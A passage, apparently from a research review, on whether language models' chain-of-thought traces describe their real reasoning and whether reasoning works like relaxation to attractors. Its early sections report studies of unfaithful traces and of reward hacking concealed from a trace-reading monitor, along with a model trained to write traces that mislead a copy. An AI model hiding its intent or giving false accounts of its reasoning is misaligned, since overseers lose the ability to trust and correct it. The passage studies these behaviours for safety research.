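Brauer and colleagues cite another reply, an argument by Emmons and colleagues that when models can't do a task without writing out steps, they struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor that reads the trace unless they get significant help. This is plausible for long calculations, where the model has to write down intermediate values. The argument gives much less reason to trust a trace on a question the model could have answered immediately.

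The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly exempt research into how tokens help the model itself. Their strongest evidence is against treating a trace as a true description, while the replies mostly defend the claim that the model can use a trace to compute.

### Whether the text gives the real reasons

Researchers can test a model's description of its reasoning by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Brauer and colleagues recount that Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by building a bias into the examples in a prompt. Models wrote plausible reasoning that left out the bias. If the correct option is (A) in every example, for instance, a model might choose (A) for the next question because of that pattern but justify the choice entirely from the subject matter.

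In the same year, Lanham and colleagues found that dots in place of a chain of thought did not improve commercial models' performance. This suggested that the benefit of chain of thought in those models depended on the words, but the words could still have misstated the reasons for an answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer reasoning models by putting hints in the prompt. When the models used a hint, their traces often did not mention it. The disclosure rate was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings. A trace that omits a hint is an incomplete description of how the model reached its answer, but other steps in the trace may still have affected that answer.

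Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions that models had made before writing any reasoning. They gave two small reasoning models requests along with descriptions of available tools, and recorded whether the models called one. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict this choice from the models' internal vectors just before the reasoning began. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that did not, the probe scored the tool-call case higher more than 90% of the time, for both models on both benchmarks tested.

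They also changed these vectors as the models ran. They subtracted the average vector for cases without a tool call from the average for cases with one, then added or removed the resulting direction. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned before acting. One request was to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Without this change, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With the direction added, it argued that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. The models often justified such reversals in their traces with invented facts or default values.

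This is good evidence that a trace can justify a choice without revealing what caused it, but weaker evidence that the choice comes before the reasoning. A probe may detect features of the request that make one outcome likely, such as the absence of any suitable tool, before the model has chosen. The intervention also continued while the model was writing, so it could have affected the choice through the trace as well as before it. And choosing whether to call a tool may need little serial computation, unlike long multiplication, so the result doesn't establish how early models settle on answers to harder problems.

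Training can also make a trace a less accurate description of the model's reasoning. In one experiment in *Not All LLM Reasoning*, the researchers rewarded a model for answering correctly while writing a trace that misled an untrained copy. The model learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. It used the cue word to find the right answer in the trace.

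According to Brauer and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that strong training pressure to satisfy a monitor that reads the trace can backfire. The model may keep exploiting flaws in its reward while hiding its intent behind reasoning that the monitor accepts.

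## Networks built to settle on a solution

Some neural networks are designed to relax. They keep a state of fixed size, apply the same rule to it repeatedly, and read the answer from the final state. Comparing a written trace to relaxation means assuming that the trace has features such as a resting point and a region that leads to it. In networks designed to relax, researchers can measure those features directly. They have found that these networks can settle on a wrong answer, or give a right one without settling.

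### Hopfield's network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities*, described a network that stores memories as attractors. In a common version, each unit has the value +1 or −1. Each pair of units i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, the same in both directions. A positive weight pushes the two units toward the same value, and a negative weight pushes them toward opposite values. The network updates one unit at a time by the rule

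xᵢ → sign(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ)

and leaves the unit alone if the sum is zero. The energy is

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

which is low when the units mostly take the values that their weights favour.

Take three units with w₁₂ = 1, w₁₃ = −2 and w₂₃ = −3, and start with all of them at +1.

| Unit updated | Weighted sum | State afterwards | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | +1, +1, +1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1, +1, +1 | 2 |
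| 2 | −1 − 3 = −4 | −1, −1, +1 | −6 |
| 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | −1, −1, +1 | −6 |

The network has reached a fixed point when further updates no longer change its state. Updates never raise the energy, because flipping a unit changes the energy by minus the unit's weighted input sum times the change in the unit, and the update rule always moves the unit in the direction of that sum. We can compute the energy without knowing which memory is correct.

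The mirror image (+1, +1, −1) is also an attractor, with the same energy, −6. If it is the intended memory, the run in the table ended in a spurious attractor. Only unit 3 was wrong in the starting state, and updating it first would have corrected it. The state (−1, +1, −1) also has one wrong unit, but from there the network reaches the memory whatever order the units are updated in. Hopfield found that such a network can recover a whole memory from any large enough part of it. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes the process as similar to gradient descent on an energy landscape and reviews its use as a model of how cells take on different types.

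The guarantee depends on updating one unit at a time. If all three units update together from +1, +1, +1, every weighted sum is negative and they all flip to −1. On the next update they all flip back, so the network alternates between the two states forever and its energy stays at 4.

In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton (1986) treated understanding a situation as a network settling into a stable state, and a train of thought as a series of such settlings, each of which changes the input to the next. In their tic-tac-toe example, one network settles on a move and another settles on the opponent's reply. They also discussed long multiplication on paper, where a person finds one easy result, writes it down, and looks at the page again.

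On this account, relaxation happens within each step, but the sequence of steps doesn't have to relax. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 could misremember 47 × 6 as 292, settle firmly on that number and then just as firmly on the sum, and finish with the wrong answer, 1702.

### From memories to puzzles

A Hopfield memory receives its question only as a starting state. A network that solves problems can instead consult the question x at every update:

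z → f(z; x)

where z is a list of numbers and f is a trained network that uses the same weights each time. This is how the square-root recipe works, since it compares every guess with 2. Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, define their output as a state z\* that satisfies z\* = f(z\*; x). They can find it with any numerical method for solving equations, and training doesn't need to store the steps that led there.

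Two models from 2025 applied this kind of repetition to puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from Wang and colleagues at Sapient, updates two internal states at different rates. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small network to update a current answer and a set of working values that support it. Both learned from only 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard 9 × 9 Sudokus. An answer counts only if every cell is right. HRM solved 55% and TRM about 85%. Language models available in early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved none.

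HRM's training method assumes that a correct solution is a fixed point of the network. Jolicoeur-Martineau cautioned that this assumption is too strong for TRM, because the updates get smaller during training but don't reach zero.

### Equilibrium Reasoners

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) aimed to improve the attractors, the stable states a network settles into. They hypothesized that extra computation helps when these states correspond to correct solutions and are easy to reach. They tested this by making one change at a time to turn an ordinary network into an iterative one, and then adding methods for shaping the attractors. They call the result EqR.

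| Network | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 42 different blocks of layers, used once | 2.6% |
| 2 blocks, repeated 21 times | 32.6% |
| 16 times as many repetitions, with corrections along the way | 74.7% |
| two internal states updated at different rates | 76.5% |
| learned stopping during training | 84.8% |
| random starting states and added noise during training (EqR) | 86.4% |
| EqR run for 64 iterations instead of 16 | 93.0% |
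| EqR run for 64 iterations from each of 128 starting states | 99.8% |

The network in the top row had 105.6 million parameters and solved 93.8% of its training puzzles, so it had mostly memorized them. Reusing 2 blocks cut the parameters to 5 million and raised accuracy on new puzzles more than tenfold.

Longer runs needed a different kind of training. Comparing the output with the solution at many points in a run, but updating the weights only at the end, gave 47.1%. Updating the weights after each segment, and starting the next segment from the state where the previous one ended, gave 74.7%. Each correction therefore applied to states that the current network reaches.

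EqR adds two things to training. It starts each run from a random state, where HRM and TRM always use the same one, and it adds a little noise to each step:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + (1 − λ)(f(zₖ; x) − zₖ) + βεₖ

where εₖ is random, λ = 0.05 makes the steps slightly smaller, and β = 0.01 sets the strength of the noise. At 16 iterations this helped only slightly on Sudoku, but it raised accuracy on 30 × 30 mazes from 44.9% to 82.2%.

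#### What a small residual shows

The residual measures how far one more update would move the state:

r = ‖f(z; x) − z‖

Like the Hopfield energy, the residual can be computed without knowing the answer. In EqR's runs, lower residuals went with fewer wrong answers. The network learned this relationship, which doesn't hold for residuals in general. In the square-root recipe, for example, guesses of 1.5 and −1.5 both have a residual of 0.083, but −1.5 leads to the wrong root.

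Huang and colleagues give conditions under which a small residual does guarantee a correct answer. Suppose that inside a basin, each update shrinks the distance between any two states to at most L times what it was, with L < 1. The distance to the fixed point z\* is then limited by

‖z − z\*‖ ≤ r / (1 − L)

If L = 0.9 and the residual is 0.01, the state is within 0.1 of the fixed point. This guarantees a correct answer only if the fixed point gives the correct answer by a wide enough margin that any state within 0.1 of it does too. Otherwise, a small residual shows only that the state has nearly stopped changing.

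#### Depth and breadth

More computation can go into depth, which means running one trajectory for longer, or breadth, which means running several from different starting states. Huang and colleagues ran 512 random starts on each of 256 puzzles and distinguished four kinds of landscape:

| Attractors for a puzzle | Effect of more depth | Effect of more breadth |
|---|---|---|
| none gives the correct answer | none | none |
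| correct and wrong ones compete | helps only runs already in the correct basin | gives more chances to enter that basin |
| correct one is hard to reach | helps weakly attracted runs settle | gives more chances to enter its small basin |
| correct one is broad and stable | reliably improves the answer | adds little |

If 30% of starts lead to the correct answer, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The program then has to choose among the ten answers. If the other 70% of starts all lead to the same wrong answer, a majority vote will usually choose that one. Choosing the run with the smallest residual works if wrong attractors are less stable than correct ones, and training has to make them so. Choosing by residual could do worse than a majority vote without EqR's changes to training, but did better with them for the same number of starts.

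Breadth helped only after about four iterations, presumably because shorter runs had not yet settled anywhere.

Training stopped at 16 iterations, but the network kept improving when run for far longer. On a smaller set of Sudokus, a single run solved 84.3% at 16 iterations, 90.9% at 64, 94.6% at 256 and 96.1% at 1,024. Each iteration passes through 42 layers, so the longest run is equivalent to a network with about 43,000 layers. The 99.8% in the table came from much shorter runs combined with 128 starts.

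Most puzzles needed only a small fraction of the 1,024 iterations allowed. With a learned stopping rule, the network used an average of 59 and still solved 95.3% of the puzzles. On Sudoku, EqR behaves much like a relaxation process. The residual falls, runs from different starting points tend to agree, and running longer improves the answers.

### Settling on the wrong answer

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM often didn't stay at a solution it had reached. They erased one row or a single cell from completed Sudoku grids, and HRM kept the correct answer on only about 75% of these puzzles. It never found the answer to some puzzles with a single empty cell, because it also overwrote digits that the puzzle had supplied.

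On the hard test puzzles, HRM did stay at the solutions it found. Ren and Liu attribute the difference to training, which included only very hard puzzles and so gave HRM little practice at leaving a nearly complete grid unchanged. Adding an easier copy of each training puzzle fixed the problem and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

Averaged over all puzzles, the error fell smoothly with each round of updates. On individual puzzles, it dropped quickly to a moderate level, stayed there for many rounds, and then either fell suddenly to zero or never reached it. A smooth average can therefore come from many sudden drops at different times.

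During the flat stretches, the state often stayed near a spurious fixed point. In one example, Ren and Liu mapped starting states around a wrong attractor and the correct one. States nearer the correct attractor reached it in one or two rounds, while those nearer the wrong one stayed there for a long and varying time, sometimes forever.

They used a count of broken Sudoku rules as a possible energy function. A digit that appears c times in a row, column or box, with c > 1, adds c − 1 to the count, so a legal grid scores zero. The wrong attractor was a shallow local minimum of this count, which rose slightly along a straight line toward the correct attractor before falling to zero. They don't claim that HRM minimizes the count, and a few mapped examples couldn't establish that.

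Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing, and they improved its results by allowing it more guesses. They relabelled the digits to make nine equivalent versions of each puzzle, ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in training, and took a majority vote. With these changes and the easier training puzzles, HRM solved 96.9% of the puzzles. "Guessing" fits the long wait near a wrong attractor followed by a sudden escape. But a network can also change suddenly while relaxing, as the three-unit Hopfield network did when it lost most of its energy in one flip. The evidence is strongest against the idea that each round brings the answer a little closer.

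*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the choice of training states matters. The network starts from noise and repeatedly predicts the whole solution, taking its previous prediction as an extra input. In ordinary training, that previous prediction came from a single step based partly on the true solution. When the network then ran on its own predictions, it became increasingly confident in wrong grids. The size of its last change did not indicate whether the answer was right.

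Training the same network on predictions from its own longer runs then raised the share of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved from 32.6% to 99.2%. The size of the last change now separated correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly. The architecture and training target were unchanged, so the improvement came from learning to correct the kinds of mistakes the network itself makes.

### Right answers without rest

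Few failed TRM runs were stuck at a wrong fixed point, although the attractor account suggests they would be. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, studied 4,320 Sudokus that one trained TRM still couldn't solve after very long runs. Only 239 runs had nearly stopped at a wrong state, while in 4,073 the state was still moving irregularly.

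Shi and colleagues also found correct answers on trajectories that had not converged. In one Light-Up puzzle, where the task is to place lamps on a grid, the state was repeating a cycle of three after 2,048 updates, but the answer at that point was correct. Other runs gave correct answers while the state moved regularly or irregularly. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. An answer that was correct when the run stopped might also have been wrong a few updates earlier.

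The network's state can keep changing without changing its answer, because many states correspond to the same answer. The network scores all nine digits for each cell and outputs the one with the highest score. If the score for 7 drops from 5.1 to 4.8 while every other digit's score stays below 3, the state has changed but the network still outputs 7.

Shi and colleagues distinguished a stable answer from a stable state by adding noise to the 239 wrong near-fixed points. Even when the noise was as large as the state, every run gave the same wrong answer 64 updates later, but only 6.8% of the states had returned close to where they were before. An answer can therefore recover from disturbances, or stay wrong despite them, without the state returning to a single resting point.

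They trained EqR on six kinds of puzzle as well, using its published code, and compared it with a standard TRM.

| Puzzle | TRM | EqR |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0% | 98.8% |
| Maze-Hard | 91.6% | 87.4% |
| Light-Up | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| Nurikabe | 83.8% | 57.7% |
| Tapa | 72.8% | 17.4% |
| Heyawake | 86.4% | 18.8% |

In the last three, the solver shades cells of a grid according to numerical clues. EqR's weak results there come mainly from puzzles on which none of its runs reached a solution, rather than from choosing badly among its runs. Even when a program that knew the rules could pick out any correct answer, EqR reached only 26.7% on Tapa and 31.6% on Heyawake. A training method that produces useful attractors for Sudoku evidently doesn't necessarily produce them for other puzzles.

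Shi and colleagues leave the trained TRM unchanged and alter the puzzle it receives. Their program fills in a tentative digit, restarts the network, and repeats this until an answer passes a check based on the network's own confidence score. Because the puzzle is an input to every update, adding a digit changes where the state can settle. At one wrong resting point, adding a digit raised the relative size of the next update from about 0.0000002 to 0.225, so the state no longer rested there. The method solved 99.7% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

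Language models now solve many puzzles of this kind in writing. On 60 problems of the last four types in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.3% and Claude Opus 5 75.0%, compared with an average of 91.7% for Shi and colleagues' method. A high score alone doesn't show whether a model reached its written solution by relaxation.

### Latent chains of thought

COCONUT and CODI are both latent reasoners, which feed an internal vector back in as the next input. COCONUT's training replaces written steps with vectors in stages. CODI is trained to match the internal state that a model with written steps has when it reaches the answer. Both are closer to chain of thought than the Sudoku solvers are, because they add each new vector to a sequence and keep the earlier ones available.

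Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, compared the two on 8,792 grade-school math problems. Both used GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, and took exactly six latent steps. The main measure of stability was

λ(t) = log(‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖ / ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖)

which is negative when a step is shorter than the one before it. It was negative throughout for CODI, whereas COCONUT had a sharp positive spike partway through. In two-dimensional plots, CODI's vectors stayed in two dense groups and COCONUT's spread outward. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that CODI behaves as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system.

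Six steps are too few to establish that CODI converges. Shrinking steps don't guarantee convergence, since steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually cover any distance. CODI's consecutive steps also tended to point in opposite directions, which looks more like moving back and forth between two regions than approaching a point. After extra training that tied each vector to a written step, CODI spread outward in one set of plots, as COCONUT did.

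A more direct test would be to start CODI from slightly different vectors, or run it beyond six steps, and see whether the trajectories converge. Duraipandian and colleagues added noise to the question instead, so the disturbed runs involved slightly different problems. COCONUT's vectors moved further than CODI's in proportion to their size, which the researchers attribute to COCONUT's vectors being smaller to begin with. The results support a real difference between the two models but are not enough to justify the term "attractor".

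### Settling before each word

A language model can also relax while producing a single token. In *Solve the Loop* (2026), Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad describe Attractor Models, in which an ordinary transformer proposes a vector for the next token and a second, usually smaller network refines it:

yₜ₊₁ = T(yₜ, y₀)

where y₀ is the original proposal. The program stops when the relative size of the change falls below a set limit, and then turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

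The refining network needed y₀ in every update to converge reliably. When it received y₀ only as a starting point, 12.4% of tokens converged within the allowed number of steps, compared with 99.7% when it received y₀ every time. If y₀ is left out of the updates, the rule is the same for every text, and nothing in it makes the resting point depend on the text.

The models predicted text better than ordinary transformers of the same size. At 770 million parameters, their perplexity (lower is better) was 12.09, compared with 13.08 for the transformer. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it was 15.21, compared with 22.37 for the same-size transformer and 17.26 for a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text.

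Once trained, however, the models produced their best output after one refinement step, and the unrefined proposal was nearly as good. The transformer had learned to start close to the fixed point, an effect Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call equilibrium internalization. So a network can benefit from relaxation during training but need almost none when it runs.

A 27-million-parameter model using the same approach solved 91.4% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% of those in Maze-Hard. Shi and colleagues corrected an error in the published code and retrained the model, which then solved 94.8% of a subset of the Sudokus but only 53.6% of the mazes.

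In a written trace, this settling ends before each token appears. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts a new settling process for the next one, much as in Rumelhart and colleagues' account of thinking, so the trace as a whole still doesn't have to relax.

### How written traces differ

The Sudoku solvers overwrite their state. When one of them changes a 5 to a 7, the next update starts from the 7. A language model can write "wait, that should be 7", but both digits stay in the prefix, and the model can attend to either. Helbling and colleagues say that models that write one token at a time cannot revise earlier decisions. Such models cannot change the tokens they have already written, but a later correction can change the final answer.

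A growing text also has no residual in the sense used for EqR, because we can't subtract one text from a longer one. We therefore have to rely on readouts such as the preferred answer, which can stay the same while the state keeps changing, as happened in some of Shi and colleagues' runs.

The starting state and any added noise determine a solver's whole run, so with the noise fixed, each starting state either leads to a particular attractor or never settles. A language model that samples its tokens can reach different answers from the same prefix, so a prefix belongs to a basin only with some probability. The language model's feedback is also limited to whole tokens, whereas EqR can move a small distance toward a solution.

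Finally, the solvers learned to settle because their training required it. EqR has to give the correct solution at the end of each segment, including segments that begin close to it, so training penalizes moving away from an answer it has already found. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was rewarded once per trace, for a final answer after which the trace ended, so the reward didn't directly teach it to keep a correct answer while it continued writing. Without such practice, a model can solve extremely hard Sudokus and still ruin a grid with one empty cell, as HRM did.

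Reinforcement learning partly resembles Helbling and colleagues' method, because the model learns from text it wrote itself. Some of that text contains mistakes, and training favours the attempts that recover from them and reach the right answer. A reasoning model could therefore learn to correct the errors it often makes but leave unfamiliar ones uncorrected.

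## Whether any quantity falls steadily along a trace

Two quantities measured from rollouts could serve as an energy function for a written trace. The first is the potential, the chance of ending correctly. If a trace moves steadily toward the solution, the potential should rise, so 1 minus the potential could serve as the energy. The second is the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they are spread and should fall as the model narrows its choices.

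### Why the potential stays level on average

Suppose a model is partway through a problem with a potential of 0.4. Its next step either uses a helpful symmetry, which raises the potential to 0.7, or starts down a dead end, which lowers it to 0.1. The two are equally likely. In 100 such traces, we would expect:

| Potential after the step | Traces | End correctly | End wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
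| 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The average potential after the step is still 0.4. This has to be so, because finishing from the earlier prefix means drawing the next token and then finishing from there. The potential is therefore already an average over the possible next tokens:

pₖ(a\*) = Σ_c p(c | Q, c₁, …, cₖ) · pₖ₊₁(a\*)

where pₖ₊₁(a\*) is the potential once token c has joined the prefix. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example.

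The equality requires the trace and the rollouts to follow the same sampling procedure, including the same limit on total length. Bachmann and colleagues apply this limit by subtracting the number of tokens already written from the 32,000 allowed.

A model that answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts therefore has an average potential of 0.4 at every point along its traces, regardless of how well it reasons. A constant potential is not evidence against relaxation, because rollouts include the steps still to come. For example, the square-root recipe has a potential of 1 at every line when it starts from a positive guess.

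The average does rise if we keep only the traces that end correctly. Of the 40 successes in the table, 35 went through 0.7 and 5 through 0.1, which gives an average of 0.625. The 60 failures average 0.25. In general, the average among successes after one step is

pₖ + v / pₖ

where v is the variance of the next potential. Here v is 0.09, so the average is 0.4 + 0.225. A variance is never negative, so the average among successes never falls. This is Proposition 1 of Bachmann and colleagues, who prove it with Bayes' rule and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. They take it to reflect the intuition that a chain of thought accumulates evidence and converges toward the correct solution.

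But the rise comes from selecting the successes, and it would appear without any reasoning. If a program guesses a three-digit binary code by flipping a coin for each digit, its potential starts at 1/8 and rises to 1/4, 1/2 and 1 in every successful run. Selecting the failures likewise raises the average probability of failing, from 0.6 to 0.75 in the table.

### Potential curves on competition problems

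Individual curves can still show where a model's difficulties lie. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME-2024 and kept the correct ones, leaving out problems that a model always solved. They divided each trace into 20 chunks, estimated the potential from 128 continuations at each point, and looked for four features:

- An insight is a rise of at least 40 percentage points in one chunk, not counting the end of the trace.
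- A tangent is a fall of at least 30 points, over any number of chunks.
- A late spike means that the potential was still below 5% at the second-to-last point, which usually indicates a lucky guess.
- A monotone curve never falls by more than 10 points from one chunk to the next.

| Model | Monotone | Insight | Tangent | Late spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
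| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Even among successes, and with a generous tolerance, only 15% to 45% of the curves were monotone. The range was 30% to 45% on MATH-500 and 42% to 73% on the short programs of HumanEval, where Bachmann and colleagues tested three models. They describe reasoning models as more erratic, but their table doesn't clearly show this. The curves of the two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, were about as uneven as those of Qwen3-0.6B.

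In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to minimize a quantity that depended on the sides of a box. The potential dropped sharply when the model tried a standard inequality that gives too loose a bound for this problem. It recovered when the model found that two of the sides must be equal, and again when the model found the root of a cubic equation. The last big rise came from simple arithmetic that this model often gets wrong. In another trace, a model set up two equations and solved for the first unknown with little change in potential. The potential rose far more when the model substituted that value to get the second unknown. A steep rise therefore marks a step that is hard for the model, though it may be easy for a person.

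Some late spikes were plainly guesses. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long trace that never raised its potential, then gave the correct answer, 80, and wrote that the answer did not follow from its reasoning.

The uneven curves are consistent with the proposition, which concerns an average, although Bachmann and colleagues present them as going against it. In the example above, 5 of the 40 successes first fell to 0.1. Large falls would be common even if the potential moved only in tiny steps. Of 100 traces at 0.5, 62.5 on average would fall to 0.2 before reaching 1, and a fifth of those would go on to succeed. Those 12.5 traces are a quarter of the 50 successes, so at least a quarter of successful traces that began below 0.5 would contain a tangent.

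Sampling noise adds to the unevenness. If the true potential stayed at 0.5 throughout, estimates from 128 continuations would still fall by more than 10 points at about 6% of steps, so more than half of such curves would not count as monotone. Noise is smaller when the potential is near 0 or 1, and it is unlikely to produce a jump of 40 points. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), Bigelow and colleagues showed that much of the apparent token-to-token volatility in such estimates is noise.

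Estimates from smaller samples are even less reliable. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) estimates the potential, under the name "continuation value", from 8 or 16 rollouts. Estimates of zero were common and were sometimes followed by higher ones. If the true potential is 0.1, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time, so an estimate of zero doesn't mean that the trace can no longer succeed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reduces the effect of noise by counting a potential as high only if at least 64% of 50 rollouts succeed. It also distinguishes gradual rises from sudden ones, in which a single step accounts for at least half of the total rise.

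Genuine jumps may also matter less than they seem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* compared continuing from the state after a jump with starting again, and found that a fresh attempt could almost always reach such a state with the same total computation. The progress a jump marks therefore rarely depends on the particular steps that came before it in the trace.

### Choosing the steps that help

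Traces with steadily rising potential exist. Bachmann and colleagues built some by sampling several candidate chunks, estimating the potential after each, and keeping the best. The potential rose much more steadily in these traces than in ordinary ones, and the text was more concise.

This selection breaks the martingale property. In the earlier example, choosing the better of two candidate steps raises the average from 0.4 to 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55, because the result is 0.7 unless both candidates are bad. But the program needs the correct answer to measure the potential, just as we needed √2 to measure a guess's error. The potential rises because of the program's choices, so the rise is little evidence of how the model behaves when it writes alone. With unlimited candidates, the method could find a lucky guess and treat it as the best next step.

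### Borrowing part of a stronger model's trace

A model's potential can also rise on average when another model writes the steps. An old AIME problem asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. It becomes easy once someone points out that

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

because setting n = 28 gives 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. Bachmann and colleagues tested whether partial traces can help weaker models in the same way. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the opening parts of traces by Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, and gave two Qwen2.5 models parts of the clean solutions that Qwen3-235B writes after its reasoning. As little as 20% of the text significantly raised accuracy and let the weaker models solve problems they had previously failed. Help from the same model family worked better, but traces from GPT-OSS-20B helped too.

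A weaker model given another model's trace might just copy the answer from it. To check for this, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, cut traces into ten segments and revealed them one at a time to four weaker models. On AIME problems, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the trace. When they could continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came before that point.

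Some of those were problems the weaker model could solve alone, so Cheng and colleagues examined 494 successes on problems that the weaker model had failed without help and where the answer had not yet appeared in the borrowed text. A language model classified the borrowed text as offering a general approach in 48% of these cases and concrete intermediate results in 47%.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, got much weaker results on problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts. They gave each model 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace. On mathematics problems this hard for all ten models tested, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. When each model had its own set of hard problems, the average success rate was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the supplied excerpts already contained the correct answer. Models sometimes rejected that answer and gave a wrong one.

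The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Bachmann and colleagues measured accuracy over whole benchmarks, which include problems slightly too hard for the weaker model, whereas Li and Goyal kept only problems that the weaker model almost never solved. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) also found only partial recovery. Two smaller models gained 6 to 8 points when they continued a trace by Llama-3.1-70B.

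These experiments show that a prefix can contain useful progress before it contains an answer. They also show that its potential depends on which model continues it, so the text alone doesn't have a fixed height on an energy landscape.

### The entropy of the answers

The second candidate doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If pₖ(a) is the probability that rollouts from a prefix end in answer a, the answer entropy is

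Hₖ = −Σₐ pₖ(a) log pₖ(a)

The entropy of the answers is zero when every rollout gives the same answer and largest when all the answers are equally common. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

Suppose the earlier example has only one possible wrong answer. The entropy starts at 0.673 nats. It becomes 0.611 if the potential rises to 0.7 and 0.325 if it drops to 0.1, an average of 0.468. Entropy falls on average although the average chance of success is still 0.4, and it falls most on the branch that usually ends in failure.

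The expected entropy of the answer distribution can't rise along a trace when the trace and the rollouts follow the same sampling procedure. The present answer distribution is the average of the possible next ones, and because entropy is concave, the average entropy of several distributions is never more than the entropy of their average. Individual traces can still become less certain, for example when a potential of 0.1 rises to 0.4.

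Answer entropy therefore passes the second test on average, but so does the entropy of the coin-flipping program, which is wrong seven times out of eight. The program's entropy drops from 2.08 nats to 1.39, 0.69 and 0 in every run because each flip leaves one fewer choice to make.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, asked whether the shape of the fall in entropy is more informative than the fall itself. Zhao sampled five completions after each step of a trace by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and called the trace monotone if entropy rose by no more than 0.01 nats at any step.

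| Benchmark | Monotone traces | Accuracy if monotone | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| MATH-500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |

In a pilot on 300 GSM8K problems, the total drop in entropy did not predict correctness. This makes sense if most traces end with nearly all completions in agreement, because the total drop then mainly reflects the entropy at the start.

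Monotone traces were more accurate, but their accuracy may not come from steady progress. A trace whose completions all agree at every step has zero entropy throughout and counts as monotone, which probably happens most on easy questions. Zhao adjusted for rough measures of difficulty and length in the pilot, and the association remained. Five completions also give only a coarse estimate of entropy. An answer with a probability of 0.9 appears in all five only 59% of the time, so the estimate can change between steps even when the model's answer probabilities don't. Zhao also generated the traces at a lower sampling temperature than the completions, which made the choice of tokens in the traces less random. The guarantee that entropy falls on average doesn't strictly apply when the temperatures differ.

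*ERR+* (2026) reports that the running average of next-token entropy falls more sharply in correct traces, and uses this pattern to design a training reward. But next-token entropy is different from uncertainty about the final answer. A model can assign high probability to one next token while its final answer is still uncertain, or split probability between two phrasings that lead to the same answer.

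### When growing certainty goes with growing correctness

Falling entropy would be more informative if it usually favoured the truth. In a separate paper from *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state this as a condition. Among steps that reduce answer entropy, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability must rise on average:

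E[log pₖ(a\*) − log pₖ₋₁(a\*) | Hₖ < Hₖ₋₁] > 0

The log-probability of the correct answer may rise on average over many questions and the model's own traces, even if some single steps leave it unchanged or lower it. Falling entropy doesn't imply such an average rise. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a step moves the probability of the correct one from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats in both cases, but the log-probability of the correct answer changes by −0.51 on average.

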